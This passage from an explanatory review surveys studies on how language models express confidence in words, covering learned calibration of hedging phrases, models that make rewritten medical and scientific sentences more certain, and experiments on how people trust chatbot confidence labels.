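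Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested whether probability words can help detect wrong answers. They first used earlier research, including the review by Vogel and colleagues, to compile the probabilities people assign to 115 expressions, such as 85.3% for "very likely" and 25% for "doubtful". They then instructed GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to include expressions from the list in their answers to exam questions, and scored each answer by averaging the probabilities of its expressions.

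The researchers measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The human values did better than guessing in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. For GPT-4o on science questions, they beat two standard methods that use the model's internal probabilities or compare several of its answers. But for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, the result was only 0.41, which means that confidently worded answers were slightly more likely to be wrong.

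### Learning what a model's words are worth

Duan and colleagues therefore developed VOCAL, a method that replaces the human values with values learned from a model's record. It works as follows:

1. The model answers questions with known answers and uses uncertainty expressions as it does so.
2. The program records which expressions each answer contains and whether the answer is right.
3. It gives every expression a value between 0 and 1, and averages these into a score c for each answer.
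4. It adjusts the values to make the total penalty as small as possible. The penalty is −log(c) for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one.

If each answer contained only one expression, the best value for an expression would be the share of answers containing it that were right. For instance, if 30 of 50 answers with "very likely" were right, "very likely" would get 0.6, whatever people take it to mean. An expression that occurs in only a few answers has the same problem as a small leaf, because one more wrong answer could change its value a lot.

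To reduce this problem, VOCAL pulls the values of similar expressions closer together. By default, it measures similarity by shared sequences of three characters or words. If it uses characters, this is a poor measure, because it rates "likely" as more similar to "unlikely" than to "very likely". But VOCAL pulls the values together only weakly, so this may do little harm.

The learned values did better than the human ones. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.41 to about 0.6, and on the science questions it reached 0.70. Values learned from one model also worked fairly well for others, with scores between 0.60 and 0.72. But a score of 0.6 is still not very useful to a patient, because a wrong answer will look at least as good as a right one in about four of ten comparisons.

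The paper's most striking result is a table of what GPT-4o's words are worth on science questions:

| Expression | Human value | Learned value for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| Sure | 83% | 83.9% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 67.7% |
| Very likely | 85.3% | 35.5% |
| Likely | 65.5% | 0% |

GPT-4o's learned values of 0.355 for "very likely" and 0 for "likely" are probably not the proportions of its answers that were right. The lowest value in the published table is exactly 0, the highest is exactly 1, and all are multiples of 1/31. This pattern would arise if the researchers had taken two-decimal scores spanning a range of 0.31 and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. If the original scores ran from 0.65 to 0.96, for example, "very likely" would have been 0.76. The table is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o's "very likely" answers were less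 reliable than its "absolutely certain" ones, but weak evidence of how often they were right.

### Why the two studies can both be right

Petridis and colleagues conclude that models follow human meanings of probability words closely, while Duan and colleagues conclude that models and humans diverge, but the two studies measured different things. A weather forecaster may know that people take "likely" to mean about 70%, yet it may rain on only half of the days when the forecast called rain "likely". Finding this problem requires comparing the forecasts with a record of rainy days, because asking the forecaster to define "likely", or to convert 70% to a word and back, would not reveal it.

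A model can define "likely" as a 75% probability and still use the word for answers that are right half the time. The instructions in the VOCAL experiments may have made this worse, because a model that must include uncertainty expressions in every answer will include them even when it has no uncertainty to express.

A program that explains a decision tree takes its probabilities from the tree, so the meaning of the word matters more than the language model's record on exam questions. The record matters more for a chatbot that answers medical questions by itself. Learned values could help such a chatbot's developer find doubtful answers, but a patient who reads "very likely" would take it to mean about 85%, so the developer would also have to replace the word with one that fits the model's record.

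### Can a model pass on another model's numbers?

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues came closest to testing this. They had nine models choose a likelihood term and a certainty phrase for 100 simulated values of a risk, varying the likelihood from 5% to 95% and the amount of data behind it from 50 to 950 imaginary records. The events included cancer, a flood and a good restaurant meal. Three of the models were GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, and the other six had between four and eight billion parameters.

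The models usually gave the same answer when asked the same question again, but the probability words they chose often did not match the numerical probabilities, especially for certainty. For instance, a model lost points if it called one probability "likely" and a higher one "unlikely". Changing only the setting could also affect a model's performance.

Part of the certainty task was practically impossible. Values based on 850 records vary only about 6% more than values based on 950, and a sample of 100 values is too small to show such a difference reliably. The scoring could also penalise sensible answers. Values for a 5% risk based on 50 records are about as close together as values for a 50% risk based on 200 records. A model that called both estimates equally certain would lose points, because the scoring depended only on the number of records.

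But this can't explain all the errors. In a second version, the researchers gave the models the most likely value and the number of records directly. The setting then made less difference, but the models still chose poorly matching words. Since the models no longer had to calculate anything, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in choosing the words.

A developer could avoid that difficulty by choosing the phrase with a fixed rule and asking the language model only to make the text easier to read. But models also change phrases they are supposed to keep. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from X-ray reports. The table shows how often the new sentence expressed a different degree of certainty.

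| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray report, paraphrased | X-ray report, simplified for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 38% | 44% | 26% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 75% | 29% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 60% | 75% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 58% | 31% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 69% | 38% | 26% |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence more certain as less certain. In one case, an X-ray report listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, but Qwen3 8B presented the disease as the cause. Journalists do this too. According to earlier research that Belem, Wu and colleagues cite, the media exaggerate about 30% of scientific findings.

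The percentages are rough because another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged which sentence was more certain. It agreed with the average human judgement more closely than a typical person did, but people disagreed a lot on this task. The researchers chose only half of the X-ray sentences for containing an expression of doubt, such as "suggests". Changes may be more common in those sentences because the expression can be left out.

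Repeated rewriting made the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had increased the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A medical text could easily go through several rounds, for example if one program summarises a result, another simplifies it and a third translates it. Instructions to preserve certainty helped but did not solve the problem.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a more specific kind of instruction. The language model gets a sentence and a list of hedging words that match the intended confidence, and uses them to rewrite the sentence. Each word comes with a curve showing how much confidence it conveys. But these curves come from a group of language models, so if those models wrongly rate "possible" at 51%, the rewritten sentences will repeat the error.

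None of these experiments tested whether a language model would preserve both parts of "Your risk is about 5%, based on 19 similar people". Numbers are at least easy to check, because a program can search the rewritten text for "5%" and "19" and reject any version missing either one. That check would not catch "Your risk is at least 5%, based on 19 similar people", which contains both numbers but changes the meaning. It is safer to let the language model write only the text around the original sentence.

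### What do users make of a model's wording?

People tend to trust answers too much when a model does not signal doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

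The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.78 on the measure Duan and colleagues used. People who read the explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations did not convey it. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes.

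In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their estimates accordingly. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers did not improve. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much without a better one, and when people overruled the model, they were right only 33% of the time.

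Hedging phrases have to appear in the right places. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, answers that began with "I'm not sure, but..." made people more cautious but no more accurate. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports that the phrase reduced people's overreliance on wrong answers, but it seems to have put them off some right ones too.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* shows that the effect of expressing doubt depends heavily on which choices the doubt accompanies. In the experiment, 210 people judged whether an AI had picked the right puzzle piece from a spoken description. With the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong choices. The researchers then added a precise description of the piece, plus an expression of doubt in cases they knew to be wrong. With these messages, people accepted 36% of the wrong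 choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones. In real use, however, the wrong choices are not known in advance. When the researchers placed the doubt according to the model's own uncertainty, expressing it could do more harm than good.

Tentative wording can also make it unclear what the answer is. Wu and colleagues had 304 people rate claims before and after reading an AI's response that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Detailed responses with medium confidence changed people's beliefs the most. Some people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood what it was. This shift was more common when the response expressed low confidence. A patient could similarly read "it might perhaps be unlikely that you will develop heart disease" and be unsure whether the news is good.

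The largest experiment on the subject compared ways of displaying a chatbot's confidence. Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 Americans a single chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw no indicator and others saw only icons for sources. The rest saw one of these:

- a label for high or low confidence, under the answer or in a separate chat bubble,
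- a percentage, either 85% or 30%,
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree" or a warning that not all sources do.

Before people learned whether the answer was right, they rated its accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average when the indicator showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. That is a very small difference for indicators as far apart as 85% and 30%. Labels led to only slightly more trust than percentages, although most of the eight people the researchers had interviewed beforehand preferred percentages.

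Right and wrong answers were equally likely to carry a high-confidence label, so more trust was not an improvement, and the experiment could not show whether an accurate indicator would help people reject wrong answers. It does suggest that a small label under a fluent answer is easy to overlook. In a survey of 1,000 AI users by the same researchers, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice, but asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer.

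Once people learned whether the answer was right, the format no longer affected their trust. Trust rose by about half a point when the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points when it was wrong. It also fell further on average after high confidence than after low confidence. Warren, Eser and colleagues therefore suggest that chatbots should err on the side of low confidence. That would protect a chatbot's reputation, but it could lead patients to dismiss good answers. A label that implies 60% when an answer has an 85% chance of being right is as inaccurate as one that implies 85% when the chance is 60%.
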